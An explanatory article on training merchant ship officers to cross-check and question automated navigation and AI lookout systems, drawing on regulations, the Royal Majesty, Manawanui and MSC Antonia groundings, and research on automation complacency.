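# Training seafarers to interpret data and question autonomous ship systems

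## The ships, their automated systems and the crew's task

Officers on a modern cargo ship spend much of each watch supervising machines. Satellite receivers fix the ship's position, software predicts how close other vessels will pass, an autopilot steers, and sensors monitor the engine's condition. The officers remain responsible for the outcome, and part of that responsibility is noticing a machine's error in time to act on it. Training in interpreting data and questioning automated systems prepares them to do this. The training draws on navigation, marine engineering and the psychology of how people use automation. It matters more now that shipowners are adding software that recognises objects at sea, recommends manoeuvres or, on a few ships, carries them out.

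### One night watch

On a container ship steering north along a coast at 15 knots shortly after midnight, the engine room may be empty, with the duty engineer asleep near an alarm panel. On the bridge are a lookout and the officer of the watch, who navigates on the master's behalf. The lookout is required by STCW, the convention that sets the training and watchkeeping standards of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. STCW allows an officer to act as sole lookout only in daylight, and only after judging it safe. AMSA's *Watchkeeping Standards* (2013) reprints these rules for Australian crews.

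The ship gets its position from a satellite navigation (GNSS) receiver. The receiver measures how long radio signals take to arrive from at least four satellites and uses the delays to compute latitude, longitude and time. It also derives speed and course over the ground. The signals are faint, so a stronger transmitter nearby can drown them out or imitate them. A receiver that locks on to an imitation may show a wrong position without raising an alarm.

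ECDIS, the electronic chart system, takes that position, adds the heading from the gyrocompass, and draws the ship on a chart beside the planned route. It searches the chart ahead and sounds an alarm for shallow water or for straying too far from the route. IMO's *Performance Standards for Electronic Chart Display and Information Systems (ECDIS)* (2022) allow a system with adequate backup to replace paper charts, so the crew may have no paper chart open for comparison. Both alarms depend on limits that somebody has typed in. Some companies prescribe these limits, but Denmark's accident investigators, DMAIB, found in a study of ECDIS use that prescribed settings do not always produce useful alarms in particular waters.

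Radar works without satellites. The antenna sends out microwave pulses, and the delay and direction of each echo give the range and bearing of the object that reflected it. Automatic radar plotting aid (ARPA) software tracks an echo over successive sweeps and predicts the closest point of approach (CPA). If r is the other vessel's position relative to one's own and v is its relative velocity, the ships are closest after a time t = −(r·v)/|v|², and the CPA is the length of r + tv. For example, if one's own ship is steering north at 15 knots and a ship 8 nautical miles ahead and 1 mile to starboard is steering south at 10 knots, the two close at 25 knots. They pass in 8/25 of an hour, about 19 minutes, at a CPA of 1 mile, provided both keep their course and speed.

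Accurate data can still mislead an officer. In a 2023 column for Maritime Professional, an instructor at the US Merchant Marine Academy gave the example of ARPA's speed input, which can be speed through the water or speed over the ground. If a current sets east at 3 knots, it moves both ships equally and does not change the CPA, but the southbound ship, still heading 180°, follows a course of about 163° over the ground. With ground speed selected, the screen shows 163°. An officer who takes that for the ship's heading may mistake a head-on meeting for a crossing, and the collision regulations prescribe different conduct for each.

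AIS provides a second estimate of the same encounter. The other ship broadcasts its identity and, under IMO's *Performance Standards for a Universal Shipborne Automatic Identification System (AIS)* (2024), its position, heading, and course and speed over the ground. It also sends a status, such as "at anchor", which its crew enters by hand. Equipment on the container ship compares the broadcast position with its own GNSS position and computes a CPA from the difference. Both positions normally come from satellite navigation. If the container ship's receiver places it half a mile too far east, the AIS figure drops to half a mile while the radar still gives 1 mile. AIS messages also carry no proof of who sent them. IMO (2026) has approved an alternative, the VHF data exchange system, which adds authentication to make false signals harder to pass off as real. IMO expects the new rules to enter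 into force in January 2028.

The autopilot compares the gyrocompass heading with the course the officer has set and moves the rudder to reduce the difference. In track-control mode, it also uses the GNSS position and the planned route to correct for drift. If a false position shows the ship off its route when it is actually on it, the autopilot steers the ship away from the route. The officer decides when to change to hand steering. STCW calls for a manual test of the autopilot at least once a watch, and AMSA reprints the STCW warning that, under automatic steering, it is highly dangerous for an officer to be without assistance and have to interrupt the lookout to take emergency action.

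The newest equipment on this bridge is an AI lookout assistant. Such systems combine camera images with radar and AIS data, use trained software to classify what they detect, and mark the result on a screen, often ranked by risk. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, describe the same elements on autonomous ships: day and night cameras, laser ranging, object recognition and the fusion of data from several sensors. They also note that a neural network's many interconnected parameters, and gaps in its training data, make it hard for an operator to understand or predict what it will do. Older equipment poses this difficulty less. An officer can learn that radar loses small echoes among waves, but it is much harder to learn which kinds of boat a particular network tends to miss.

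Sensors below deck measure temperatures, pressures and vibration. Monitoring software compares the readings with fixed limits or, in newer products, with patterns learned from normal running. It then sends an alarm or a suggested diagnosis to the bridge and the duty engineer. The officer on the bridge decides whether to slow down, while the engineer has to work out whether the fault is in the machinery or the sensor.

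The officer still makes the key decisions, such as whether a mile is enough with 19 minutes left, which collision rule applies, and whether it is time to alter course or wake the master. Under STCW, the officer is "primarily responsible at all times" for safe navigation and, as AMSA sets out, should take frequent compass bearings of approaching ships in clear weather and call the master if traffic causes concern. In coastal waters, the officer must also check the ECDIS position by independent means.

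### What makes a ship a MASS

Regulators may still class a ship with all of these systems as conventional. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) defines a MASS as a ship which, "to a varying degree, can operate independently of human interaction". A ship qualifies if it has autonomous or remotely operated technology that augments or replaces functions the crew on board would otherwise perform. The Code's preamble states that enhanced automation does not qualify a ship as a MASS.

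Under the Code, equipment is autonomous if its designers have built and verified it to determine control actions without human intervention under specified conditions. IMO counts acquiring and analysing information as control actions, alongside deciding and acting, so an AI lookout assistant arguably already qualifies. Read literally, the definition might also include an ordinary autopilot. In practice, whether the Code applies probably depends on its application clause, which covers a cargo ship with such systems when the flag state's administration judges that complying with other rules would be impracticable or insufficient. An administration has little reason to reach that judgment because of a camera system that advises an officer who is still keeping a full lookout.

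A ship's operational envelope is a description of its capabilities and limitations, including where it can operate, the traffic and weather it can handle, and how tasks are divided between people and software. A fallback state is a predefined state that the ship enters when it cannot stay within that envelope. Overriding means taking control of functions that are under autonomous or remote operation.

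Suppose the container ship's owner has approval for autonomous navigation in open water, and fog makes the cameras unusable. If the remaining sensors are sufficient, the cameras are outside their design limits but the ship is still inside its envelope. IMO calls this a degraded state. If the remaining sensors are not sufficient, the ship has to enter a fallback state, perhaps by slowing down or holding position, and notify the crew. The officer can override the system at any point, through a control that should be simple, immediate and independent of that system. A crew that cannot tell a degraded state from a departure from the envelope will struggle to judge when to step in.

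Older writing uses four degrees of autonomy, which Zhang and colleagues recount that IMO drew up in 2018. The degrees run from automated processes and decision support, through remote control with and then without crew on board, to full autonomy. The lowest degree is hard to reconcile with the Code's preamble, and the Code's definitions omit the degrees altogether. They refer instead to modes of operation, which can differ between functions and between phases of a voyage. The looser term "semi-autonomous ship" covers any vessel with a crew on board whose software performs some navigation or machinery tasks under the crew's supervision, whether or not a flag state treats the vessel as a MASS.

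### How common these systems are

GNSS, radar, AIS, ECDIS and autopilots are ordinary equipment on large cargo ships. AI lookout assistants are spreading, though figures are scarce. The Maritime Executive's *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill* (September 2026) reports that the shipowner Seaspan went from limited trials of one product, Orca AI, to using it on 100 ships. The figure covers only one owner and comes from a manager who led the rollout and recommends the product, but it shows that such assistants have moved beyond demonstration.

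In May 2026, IMO described the number of fully crewless or remotely operated ships as limited, with a growing number of successful trials. Known examples include the electric container ship *Yara Birkeland* in Norway and the ferries and small barge that Zhang and colleagues list among European projects. In *MASS Momentum*, Michael Kei, a vice president at the classification society ABS, describes the industry's attention shifting from early ideas of fully unmanned ships towards supervised, autonomous and remotely supported operation (Kei, 2026). The manager behind the Seaspan rollout went further and told The Maritime Executive that he did not expect to see unmanned ships in his lifetime, except in trials. Both men work for businesses with a stake in the matter, but their forecasts both imply that training should prepare officers to work on board with more software to supervise.

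### How officers qualify

That officer has usually attended a maritime college, served at sea and been assessed by a national authority. Under the 2010 amendments to STCW, IMO requires candidates for officer of the watch on ships of 500 gross tonnage or more to be at least 18 and to have 12 months' sea service in an approved training programme, documented in a record book. Without such a programme, they need 36 months. Either way, candidates must spend at least six months of that time keeping bridge watches under supervision, complete approved education and meet a set standard of competence before receiving a certificate of competency. Engineers follow a similar route, with workshop training and six months of supervised engine-room watches.

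IMO's *Adoption Of The Seafarers' Training, Certification And Watchkeeping Code* separates the operational level, where officers take charge of a watch, from the management level of masters, chief mates and senior engineers. On large ships, a qualified watch officer must serve 12 months as a watch officer to qualify as chief mate. Qualifying as master takes 36 months, or 24 if at least 12 of them were served as chief mate.

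Simulators let a college stage heavy traffic, fog or an equipment failure without risking a ship. Teaching methods vary. The Merchant Marine Academy instructor writing in Maritime Professional has students spend almost as long setting up the equipment, including checking every input and the satellite geometry, as they spend under way. The instructor marks how they used the equipment as well as whether the voyage succeeded. The certification conditions above do not cover AI lookout software, which hardly existed on merchant ships when governments agreed on them.

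### Critical thinking on a ship

Colleges and employers often call the missing skill critical thinking. The usual reference for this loose term is a study that Peter Facione of California State University, Fullerton, ran for a committee of the American Philosophical Association. He used the Delphi method, putting successive rounds of written questions to 46 experts and circulating their answers without names so that they would give more weight to arguments than to reputations. *Critical Thinking* (Facione, 1990) reports the agreed definition: "purposeful, self-regulatory judgment" which results in interpretation, analysis, evaluation and inference, together with an explanation of the considerations behind the judgment. These five and self-regulation, the habit of checking one's own reasoning, are the six core skills. More than 95% of the panel thought analysis, evaluation and inference central,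 and about 87% agreed on the other three.

The philosophers and educators who reached this consensus had college students in mind, and they did not test what makes anyone safer at work. Parts of it still apply well to ships. One of the panel's examples of interpretation is reading the data that a particular kind of instrument displays. The experts also held that using these skills in a given field can require knowledge of that field, which is a reason not to rely on a generic reasoning course alone to train deck officers. They thought that people who have the skills but fail to use them appropriately hardly count as good critical thinkers, though about a third would have left attitudes such as inquisitiveness out of the definition. Trainers don't have to settle that dispute, but they do have to address the problem behind it, which is that an officer may cross-check perfectly in the classroom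 but fail to do so at three in the morning.

For a watchkeeper, the definition narrows to working out what an output means, what it is based on, what would contradict it and when to act. The earlier AIS reading of half a mile is a prediction that the ships will pass at that distance if neither changes course or speed. It does not show whether half a mile is safe. It depends on two satellite receivers and a radio message. The radar's figure of 1 mile contradicts it, and compass bearings of the other ship's lights could help to show which figure is more accurate. Deciding when to act is decision-making, which Facione treats as closely related to critical thinking but not part of it. A watchkeeper cannot separate the two so neatly, because there is time for another radar measurement before the ships meet but not for a long investigation. An officer who cannot resolve the conflict can alter course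 early, as if the smaller figure were right.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes justify. Suppose an officer stops measuring the radar range of a headland after the GNSS position has matched it on fifty passages, even though the route runs close to rocks. The officer is complacent even if the GNSS position is correct on the next passage. In mid-ocean, it may be sensible to check the same receiver far less often, so identifying complacency requires some idea of how much checking would have been enough.

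Automation bias means following a machine's advice, or failing to act when it gives none, despite available evidence to the contrary. For example, a lookout reports a faint white light ahead, but the officer holds course because the AI assistant's screen is empty. Checking the screen more often would not have helped, because the evidence had already reached the bridge in the lookout's report.

Appropriate reliance means using a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. For example, suppose a monitoring system reports an overheating engine bearing. The engineer checks a separate gauge, finds that the bearing is hot and asks the bridge to reduce speed. A week later the same alarm sounds, but the gauge reading and the oil temperature are normal, so the engineer traces the fault to a broken sensor and leaves the engine running. An engineer who either acted on the alarm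 both times or ignored it both times would have been right only once.

Officers can question a system without distrusting it. They question an output by comparing it with another source and accepting the result, which will often be that the system was right. Distrust, the expectation that the system will be wrong, can lead to less checking. An officer who has already dismissed the lookout assistant has no reason to look where it points, and may miss an unlit boat that it has correctly marked.

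## Accidents in which crews trusted or misread automated systems

Investigators have reconstructed two groundings in enough detail to show what the officers could have noticed, and when. On the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, officers trusted the displayed position, not realizing that it no longer came from satellites. On the New Zealand navy's *Manawanui*, officers concluded that the thrusters had failed, but the autopilot was still steering the ship. Less is known about the more recent grounding of the container ship *MSC Antonia*. There is good evidence that the ship broadcast false positions, but little evidence of what its officers saw.

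### *Royal Majesty*, 1995

The *Royal Majesty* left St George's, Bermuda, for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. The last part of the voyage ran north through the Boston traffic lanes, a buoyed deep-water route that keeps large ships clear of the shoals around Nantucket Island. At 22:25 the next day, the ship ran aground on one of those shoals, 17 nautical miles west of its planned track. No one was injured, but repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

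NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the official American investigation, traces the error to a GPS antenna cable that pulled away from its connector within an hour of departure. The cable ran unprotected across the roof of the bridge, where people occasionally walked. The signal came back briefly, then disappeared at 13:12 for the rest of the voyage.

The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its heading, speed and last known position. The estimates did not allow for wind or current, and an east-northeasterly wind averaging 16 knots was slowly pushing the ship off to the west. The autopilot kept steering by these estimates as if they were satellite positions. Its designers had expected a failed GPS receiver to send blank data or no data. This receiver instead sent estimates flagged as invalid, and the autopilot's software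 did not read the flag. The map on the radar screen showed the ship on its planned track.

The autopilot had an alarm that sounded if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead-reckoning estimate. But the GPS position was now also an estimate based on the same gyrocompass and speed log, so the two positions matched and the alarm did not sound as the ship drifted away from both.

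These were the main opportunities to notice:

| Time | On the bridge | Evidence against the displayed position |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June, 13:12 | The ship follows its planned track on autopilot | The GPS receiver, in the chart room, chirps for one second and shows "SOL" and "DR" in small letters |
| 10 June, 17:00 and 18:00 | The chief officer plots hourly GPS positions | A second receiver, Loran-C, gets its position from radio stations on land |
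| 18:45 to 19:20 | The chief officer takes a radar echo for the buoy at the entrance to the lanes | Nobody sees the buoy because of glare; it is probably another one, 15 miles away |
| From 20:30 | Lookouts report a yellow light, then high red lights to port | The red lights are on Nantucket radio towers, which ships in the lanes cannot normally see |
| From perhaps 21:45 | The ship crosses shallow banks | The echo sounder measures the depth, but its alarm is set to 0 metres instead of the usual 3 |
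| 21:45 and 22:00 | The master asks about the next buoy, and the second officer says that he has seen it | He has not seen it, by eye or on radar |
| Soon after 22:10 | A lookout reports blue and white water dead ahead | The planned route is in deep water |
| 22:20 to 22:25 | The ship swerves and runs aground | |

The earliest clue was the letters on the receiver's display. None of the watch officers noticed them in 33 hours, although all of them knew what the letters meant.

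Comparing the GPS and Loran-C positions would have revealed the error almost as early. A drift of 17 miles in 33 hours averages about half a knot. If the drift was steady, the two positions were about 3 miles apart by 19:00 on the first evening and nearly 12 miles apart by noon the next day. The navigator would have expected them to agree to within a mile. The chief officer testified that he compared them at 17:00 and 18:00 and found a difference of about 1 mile. His testimony is hard to reconcile with the fact that the Loran-C receiver showed the correct position after the grounding, and the NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two receivers.

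The master had the officers plot the position by hand every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the plots were not an independent check. The marks on the paper chart matched the map on the radar screen because both came from the same source. A company circular told officers to check the position at least every 30 minutes but did not say how.

The officers had also learned from experience to wait for the alarm. GPS reception had failed before, which the crew called "chopping". The radar map jumped about, the position alarm usually sounded, and the officers switched the autopilot to a mode that held a course until the signal recovered a few minutes later. On this voyage the map moved smoothly and the alarm stayed silent. The NTSB describes this as an inversion of primary and backup, in which the officers relied on the alarm and stopped reading the display it was supposed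 to back up.

None of the four men, including the master, had previously served on a ship with an integrated bridge, which combines radar, position and steering in one console. The second officer had joined the company six weeks before the accident and had three weeks of on-the-job training, which also covered fire drills and maintenance. There was no course, simulator session, checklist or exam on the bridge system. The manufacturer sold such training, but the owner had not bought any, and no international rule required it. According to the NTSB, an officer who learns a system by watching others use it on routine days probably sees very few malfunctions, and so gets little practice in recognising them.

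The investigators named several causes besides training. The receiver had a switch for a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected it. The alarm would have alerted the officers to the antenna fault shortly after they left Bermuda. The autopilot could take positions from either GPS or Loran-C but could not compare them, and the receivers were in the chart room, out of sight of the console. The NTSB judged that the ship probably would not have grounded if the automation had suited the people using it. It recommended formal initial and recurrent training, and watchkeeping procedures that use landmarks, soundings and more than one source of position.

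### HMNZS *Manawanui*, 2024

The crew of the *Manawanui*, a naval survey and diving ship, had about three minutes to find the error, compared with 33 hours on the *Royal Majesty*. On 5 October 2024, the ship was mapping the seabed near a reef on the south coast of Upolu, Samoa, ahead of a Commonwealth summit. It was driven and steered by two azimuth thrusters, which are propellers on rotating mounts. Officers could control them by hand from the bridge or leave them to the autopilot.

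The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry* reconstructed the last minutes from the voyage data recorder, which stores bridge sound along with the orders to the thrusters and their response:

| Time | On the bridge | The ship and its thrusters |
|---|---|---|
| 18:11:13 | Officers alter course to 340°, towards land | Under manual control |
| About 18:13:08 | | Under autopilot |
| 18:14:47 | An order to the thrusters to turn right | They hold 340° |
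| 18:15:20 | A chart-system alarm sounds, and nobody on the recording comments on it | |
| 18:15:57 | The officer in charge reports "no steering to starboard" | Power is up from 40% to about 75% |
| 18:16:43 | An order for reverse thrust at 80% power | The thruster angles do not match the order |
| 18:17:00 | Full power | Both thrusters still push ahead on 340° |
| 18:17:20 | The commanding officer arrives | |
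| 18:17:59 | | The ship hits the reef at 10.7 knots |
| 18:27:40 | An officer disengages the autopilot | Control returns |

The ship travelled another 365 metres over the reef before it stuck. It later caught fire, and it sank the next day. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025) reports that 75 people were on board. All of them got off.

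There was no evidence of a power loss or a steering failure. The autopilot was holding 340°, as the crew had set it to do. The officers' attempts to stop the ship made matters worse, because the thrusters apparently responded to the commands for more power but not to the commands for direction. This kind of error is usually called mode confusion, in which a person gives a command that would work in one mode while the machine is in another. It is neither complacency nor automation bias in the sense used earlier. The NTSB used the term "mode confusion" for an aviation accident near Strasbourg in 1992, in which pilots set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees.

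One clue was the mismatch between the angle the officer ordered and the angle the thrusters took. Another was that, under autopilot, the port thruster stayed in line with the ship while the starboard one steered. The Court later used that pattern to work out which mode the ship had been in. An officer who knew the pattern and could see the indicators could have done the same from 18:14:47.

The crew did not need to diagnose the problem to recover, however. The ship's emergency cards for a thruster control failure began with switching from autopilot to manual control. That step restores control if the officer has forgotten that the autopilot is on, and rules out this simplest explanation if the thrusters have failed. Nobody did this until almost ten minutes after the ship first struck.

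The New Zealand Defence Force found clear gaps in training. Neither the commanding officer nor the officer supervising on the bridge held the navy's endorsement for this ship, and the supervisor had not finished the thruster courses. The officer in charge held the endorsement, but the Court decided that he had not been eligible for it because he had not completed the courses either. The crew had planned machinery breakdown drills for that morning but did not hold them because the reef was so close. The two officers can be heard on the recording discussing breakdown drills half a minute after the autopilot took over.

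The Court's evidence gives reason to doubt that the missing courses would have saved the ship. An officer who had completed the thruster training and held the endorsement arrived with the commanding officer 39 seconds before impact, and another endorsed officer took over the thruster controls after the grounding. The autopilot still stayed on for most of ten minutes. Both men arrived after their colleagues had described the emergency as a loss of steering, and may have found that description hard to dismiss. The case is at least as strong an argument for drills that require officers to question a colleague's diagnosis as for more hours of instruction on the equipment.

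Nobody had loaded a navigation plan for the survey into the electronic chart system, the navy had never formally cleared the ship for survey work, and the person planning the survey lacked the required qualifications. The Court listed twelve contributing factors, including haste, distraction, supervision and staffing gaps. It deliberately did not look for a single root cause because it judged that doing so would hide how the factors interacted.

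### *MSC Antonia*, 2025

The *MSC Antonia*, a Liberian-flagged ship with room for almost 7,000 standard containers, ran aground in the Red Sea on 10 May 2025. Within days the industry press attributed the grounding to GNSS interference. The public evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence in the other two cases.

Much of the evidence about the grounding of the MSC Antonia comes from companies that sell ship-tracking data. Schuler's *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership's Grounding Near Jeddah Port* (2025) reports that one of these firms, Windward, said false GPS signals had probably caused the grounding. Five days after the accident, a second firm, Pole Star Global, reached a similar view after reviewing the data itself. The headline on that story, Schuler's *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (2025), is stronger than a vendor's analysis can justify.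 Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) reports that the ship's AIS track made large jumps, with one position some 80 km inland.

The shipping company has not publicly confirmed the explanation, according to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*. Liberia's registry requires a ship's owner or master to report any grounding, as LISCR's *Maritime Investigations* explains, but such a report is not an investigator's finding. Accounts also differ on where the ship grounded. Windward placed it near the Eliza Shoals, close to Jeddah. WK Webster (2025), a cargo claims firm, put it about 20 nautical miles northwest of the city, and Riviera's *MSC box ship grounds in apparent GPS jamming incident* put it about 100 nautical miles south.

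The track is good evidence that the ship was broadcasting false positions, since a container ship cannot be 80 km inland, but it does not show that the officers believed them. The chart display normally shares its GNSS receiver with AIS and may have jumped too, but a jump that large would be obvious to anyone looking at the screen. A false position that drifted a few hundred metres towards the shoal would have been far more dangerous, and harder to detect in an AIS track. The published data also do not show whether the officers were taking radar ranges from the coast or watching the echo sounder, either of which could have revealed a false position without satellites. A minute-by-minute account like the two above would need data from the ship's voyage recorder and the crew's testimony.

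Electronic interference is better established as a hazard than as a cause of the *MSC Antonia* grounding. A European naval information centre passed on reports from masters that interference was disrupting GPS, AIS and ECDIS, and MSCIO (2025) advised ships in affected areas to consider traditional non-electronic methods. Trainers can reasonably use the grounding as a scenario if they describe the interference as suspected and do not invent what the bridge team did.

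### How officers use ECDIS on ordinary voyages

Accident investigators at the Danish (DMAIB) and British (MAIB) agencies wanted to know whether the habits they kept finding on ships that had accidents were common on other ships. DMAIB's *Application and usability of ECDIS* says that groundings since 2008 had repeatedly shown that watchkeepers did not use electronic chart systems as the designers intended. The two agencies therefore interviewed 155 users and observed officers on 31 ships of various types in European waters between February and July 2018. MAIB's *Collaborative study on the application and usability of ECDIS published* describes the method as qualitative, so the 2021 study can show how officers work and why, but not what share of the world's officers work that way.

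Officers valued the continuous display of the ship's position more than any other ECDIS feature, and they relied on it because it was nearly always right. Checking the position by other means seldom revealed a discrepancy, so some officers saw it as counterproductive, particularly when they had to enter bearings by hand. One master said that doing this with a trackball was a headache. DMAIB reports that only users who had encountered gaps in the chart data or lost GNSS without warning fully appreciated the reason for checking. This supports letting trainees experience such a failure, though the study did not test whether a simulated one has the same effect.

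The alarms were a poor safeguard because officers faced so many that they disabled or silenced them, or acknowledged them without looking into the cause. The investigators found this understandable in a busy channel, with a pilot on board and everyone looking out of the window, but harder to explain in open water, where alarms are rarer and a lone officer may not be looking at the screen. In a 2019 survey by the insurer Shipowners, which DMAIB quotes, 45% of respondents agreed that crews silenced alarms without investigating. Among third officers, usually the most junior on watch, the figure was 60%.

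Nearly all the officers named radar plotting as their main tool for avoiding collisions, but some took the closest point of approach from AIS at face value. The AIS figures were usually accurate, and users stopped thinking about their source. "Probably everyone uses AIS more than they should," one cruise ship officer told the researchers.

Most users were content with their equipment, but they often said they used only part of it and needed training, plus a refresher after time away. When something puzzled them, many asked the officer responsible for passage planning instead of opening the manual, which doesn't help if that officer is asleep or wrong. The study makes no recommendations, as the officers' union Nautilus International noted in *ECDIS shortcomings outlined in key MAIB and DMAIB report*. But AMSA's *Maritime Safety Awareness Bulletin* (2021) linked some incidents to inadequate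 training in navigation practices, and insufficient training was among the concerns of the 154 seafarers who answered the questionnaire in *From Paper to Digital*.

### What older equipment can tell us about newer systems

The *Royal Majesty* and *Manawanui* investigations dealt with a satellite receiver, alarms and autopilots. Neither involved an AI lookout or software that chooses a ship's route through traffic, so only some of their findings apply to autonomous ship systems.

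Of the lessons from these accidents, the one about shared inputs applies best to autonomous ships. If an AI lookout assistant uses the same AIS and GNSS positions as the chart display, agreement between them proves no more than agreement between the two dead-reckoning estimates did on the *Royal Majesty*. Mode confusion is probably also a risk on autonomous ships, and may be worse. The officers of the *Manawanui* had to keep track of whether the ship was under manual control or autopilot, while a ship under the MASS Code may also move between autonomous operation, remote operation, a degraded state and a fallback state.

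Recognition errors differ from the failure on the *Royal Majesty*, where a cable came loose at a known time and the receiver displayed the change. When a neural network fails to recognise an unlit wooden boat, nothing has broken and there may be no warning for the officer to read. That part of the screen is empty, as it would be for open sea. The officer might spot the boat by looking out of the window or at the raw radar picture, but not by checking the status of the equipment. The older accidents also provide no evidence about how often a particular product misses boats, or whether officers look out less once they have it.

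### Hindsight and the missing successes

A more general objection to drawing training needs from accidents is that investigators know how the voyage ended and work backwards through the evidence that pointed there. The officers on the *Royal Majesty* met the clues one at a time over a day and a half, spread across three watches and mixed with routine information, which made them harder to notice than they appear when set out in a table.

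Several of the clues had an innocent explanation at the time. The radar echo that the chief officer took for the entrance buoy appeared at about the time, bearing and distance he expected, and the sun was in his eyes. At 20:42 a fishing boat radioed a cruise ship in the area, and the fishing crew later said they had meant to warn that large cruise ships did not normally go there. NTSB thought it reasonable that the second officer did not respond, because the call gave a position 17 miles from where he believed he was and did not sound urgent. Other clues, such as the record from a printer at the back of the bridge, became clear only later. The printer recorded courses of 197° and 000° during the voyage while the ship steered 336°. This helped investigators to time the failure but would have meant little to an officer who had no reason to read it.

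Some of the crews' errors can be criticised without hindsight. The second officer told the master that he had seen the next buoy when he knew that he had not. He broke a rule to report a missing buoy, which he could have followed without knowing the outcome. On the *Manawanui*, the emergency card applied as soon as the officers thought that the thrusters had failed, even though they were mistaken. A fair test of a clue is whether an officer with a normal workload and no knowledge of the outcome had a reason to act on it. The missing buoy and the unresponsive thrusters gave the officers such a reason, but the printer did not.

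The NTSB cites a study of 100 marine casualties in which inadequate knowledge of equipment contributed to 35% of them. This figure is weaker evidence for training than it sounds, because the study counted only casualties. If officers on 35% of the ships that arrived safely had the same gaps in their knowledge, the figure would not show that the gaps caused accidents. It would be more useful to know how many crews caught the error when their equipment went wrong, and what those crews did differently.

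Accident reports rarely show how often crews catch errors, because a crew that catches one usually has no accident to report. Officers on the *Royal Majesty* had earlier noticed bad GPS data ("chopping"), changed mode and carried on, but these episodes are on record only because the ship later grounded. The ECDIS study shows that officers also skip checks and silence alarms on ordinary voyages. This makes it more likely that the accident findings apply across the industry and not just to a few careless crews. It also means that most voyages on which officers do this end safely.

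The investigations therefore show that these failures can happen to certificated officers in good visibility, and they identify the evidence that was available to them. They cannot be used to estimate how often crews miss such evidence, or how much training would change that. To find out, researchers have to present many people with the same fault and count both those who notice it and those who don't.

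## Experiments on why people stop checking reliable systems

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes the best-known experiment on this question. Forty people operated a simplified flight simulation on a desktop computer in four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while software monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The software missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch.

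The researchers controlled the software's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected. For some people, reliability stayed constant at either a high or a low level. For others, it alternated between the two every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was catching far fewer of the malfunctions the software missed than the varying-reliability group. The detection rates usually quoted are about 33% with constant reliability and 82% with varying reliability.

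The constant condition included software that was consistently poor, so trust in a good machine cannot be the whole explanation. Predictability seems to matter too. When people only had to watch the systems, they caught the failures easily, regardless of the software's reliability. The failures they missed while busy with something else were therefore not hard to see.

The experiment shows that people with other work to do stop looking at a machine that behaves the same way every time. Its percentages do not apply to ships, because the software failed repeatedly within two hours, whereas an officer may use a GNSS receiver for years without seeing it show a false position. The participants also faced no risk of running aground.

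### Attention, effort and experience

Later laboratory work, most of it from outside shipping, supports the idea that divided attention contributes to complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of this research, concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. It occurred in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. An exercise in which trainees only wait for a fault will therefore make almost all of them seem better at monitoring than they would be with other work to do.

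People who watch for rare signals find the work tedious, but they also rate it as demanding on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on perceived mental workload (described in Grier et al., 2003). This is evidence against an older explanation that monitoring requires so little effort that people drift off. An officer told to stay alert must therefore sustain hours of effort without guidance on where to direct it.

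Operators do not have to be lazy or overconfident to stop checking a reliable system. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer simulation in which simple connected units learn from repeated examples. The simulation reproduces the main laboratory findings, including the basic loss of detection, the benefit of varying reliability, and the effect of handing the task back to the operator at intervals. This shows that ordinary learning could be enough to produce the pattern, but researchers built the model to explain results they already knew, so it does not prove that people learn in the same way.

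Experience probably teaches officers where to look, but also that they will seldom find anything. *Complacency*, by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes Earl Wiener's paradoxical remark from 1981 that experience, training and knowledge all contribute to complacency. It also summarises a 2012 conference paper by the safety consultant Gemma Innes-Jones, who argued that operators weigh the lower workload of checking less against the risk of a failure, and that experience can make the risk seem smaller. The officers in the Danish and British ECDIS study reasoned similarly when they called position checks counterproductive.

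### How much checking is enough

An operator can check often enough and still miss a signal. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", as quoted by Aerossurance. The system's design may be at fault.

They argue that a low detection rate doesn't by itself show complacency. A person watching several instruments can look at only one at a time, so even someone who divides attention as well as possible will miss some signals that appear and disappear between looks. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out the best rate of checking for each instrument and then show that the person checked less often than that. The best rate depends on how often the instrument goes wrong, how quickly trouble develops and how serious a miss would be.

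*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts to supply the missing benchmark. It calculates how efficient each way of dividing attention is in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and applies the result to data from an earlier experiment. In the model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. People using automation with constant, high reliability monitored less efficiently than the others. But their efficiency improved over time, when one would expect it to fall if growing complacency explained their poor results.

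This weakens the laboratory case for complacency but does not refute it. The people with reliable automation still did worse overall, and the model's result depends on the penalties its designers chose. But it can be easier to say that a particular crew checked too little than to specify the ideal rate. By any plausible benchmark, the officers of the *Royal Majesty* should have compared their two receivers at least once in 33 hours.

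The label "complacency" also gives a trainer little to work on because it fits so many cases. Aerossurance reports that British rail investigators, reviewing accidents and incidents to track workers back to 2005, found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75% of them. Innes-Jones proposed asking whether the person failed to perceive the risk or perceived it and accepted it. An officer who doesn't know that AIS positions come from GNSS has a different problem from one who knows but is too busy to care.

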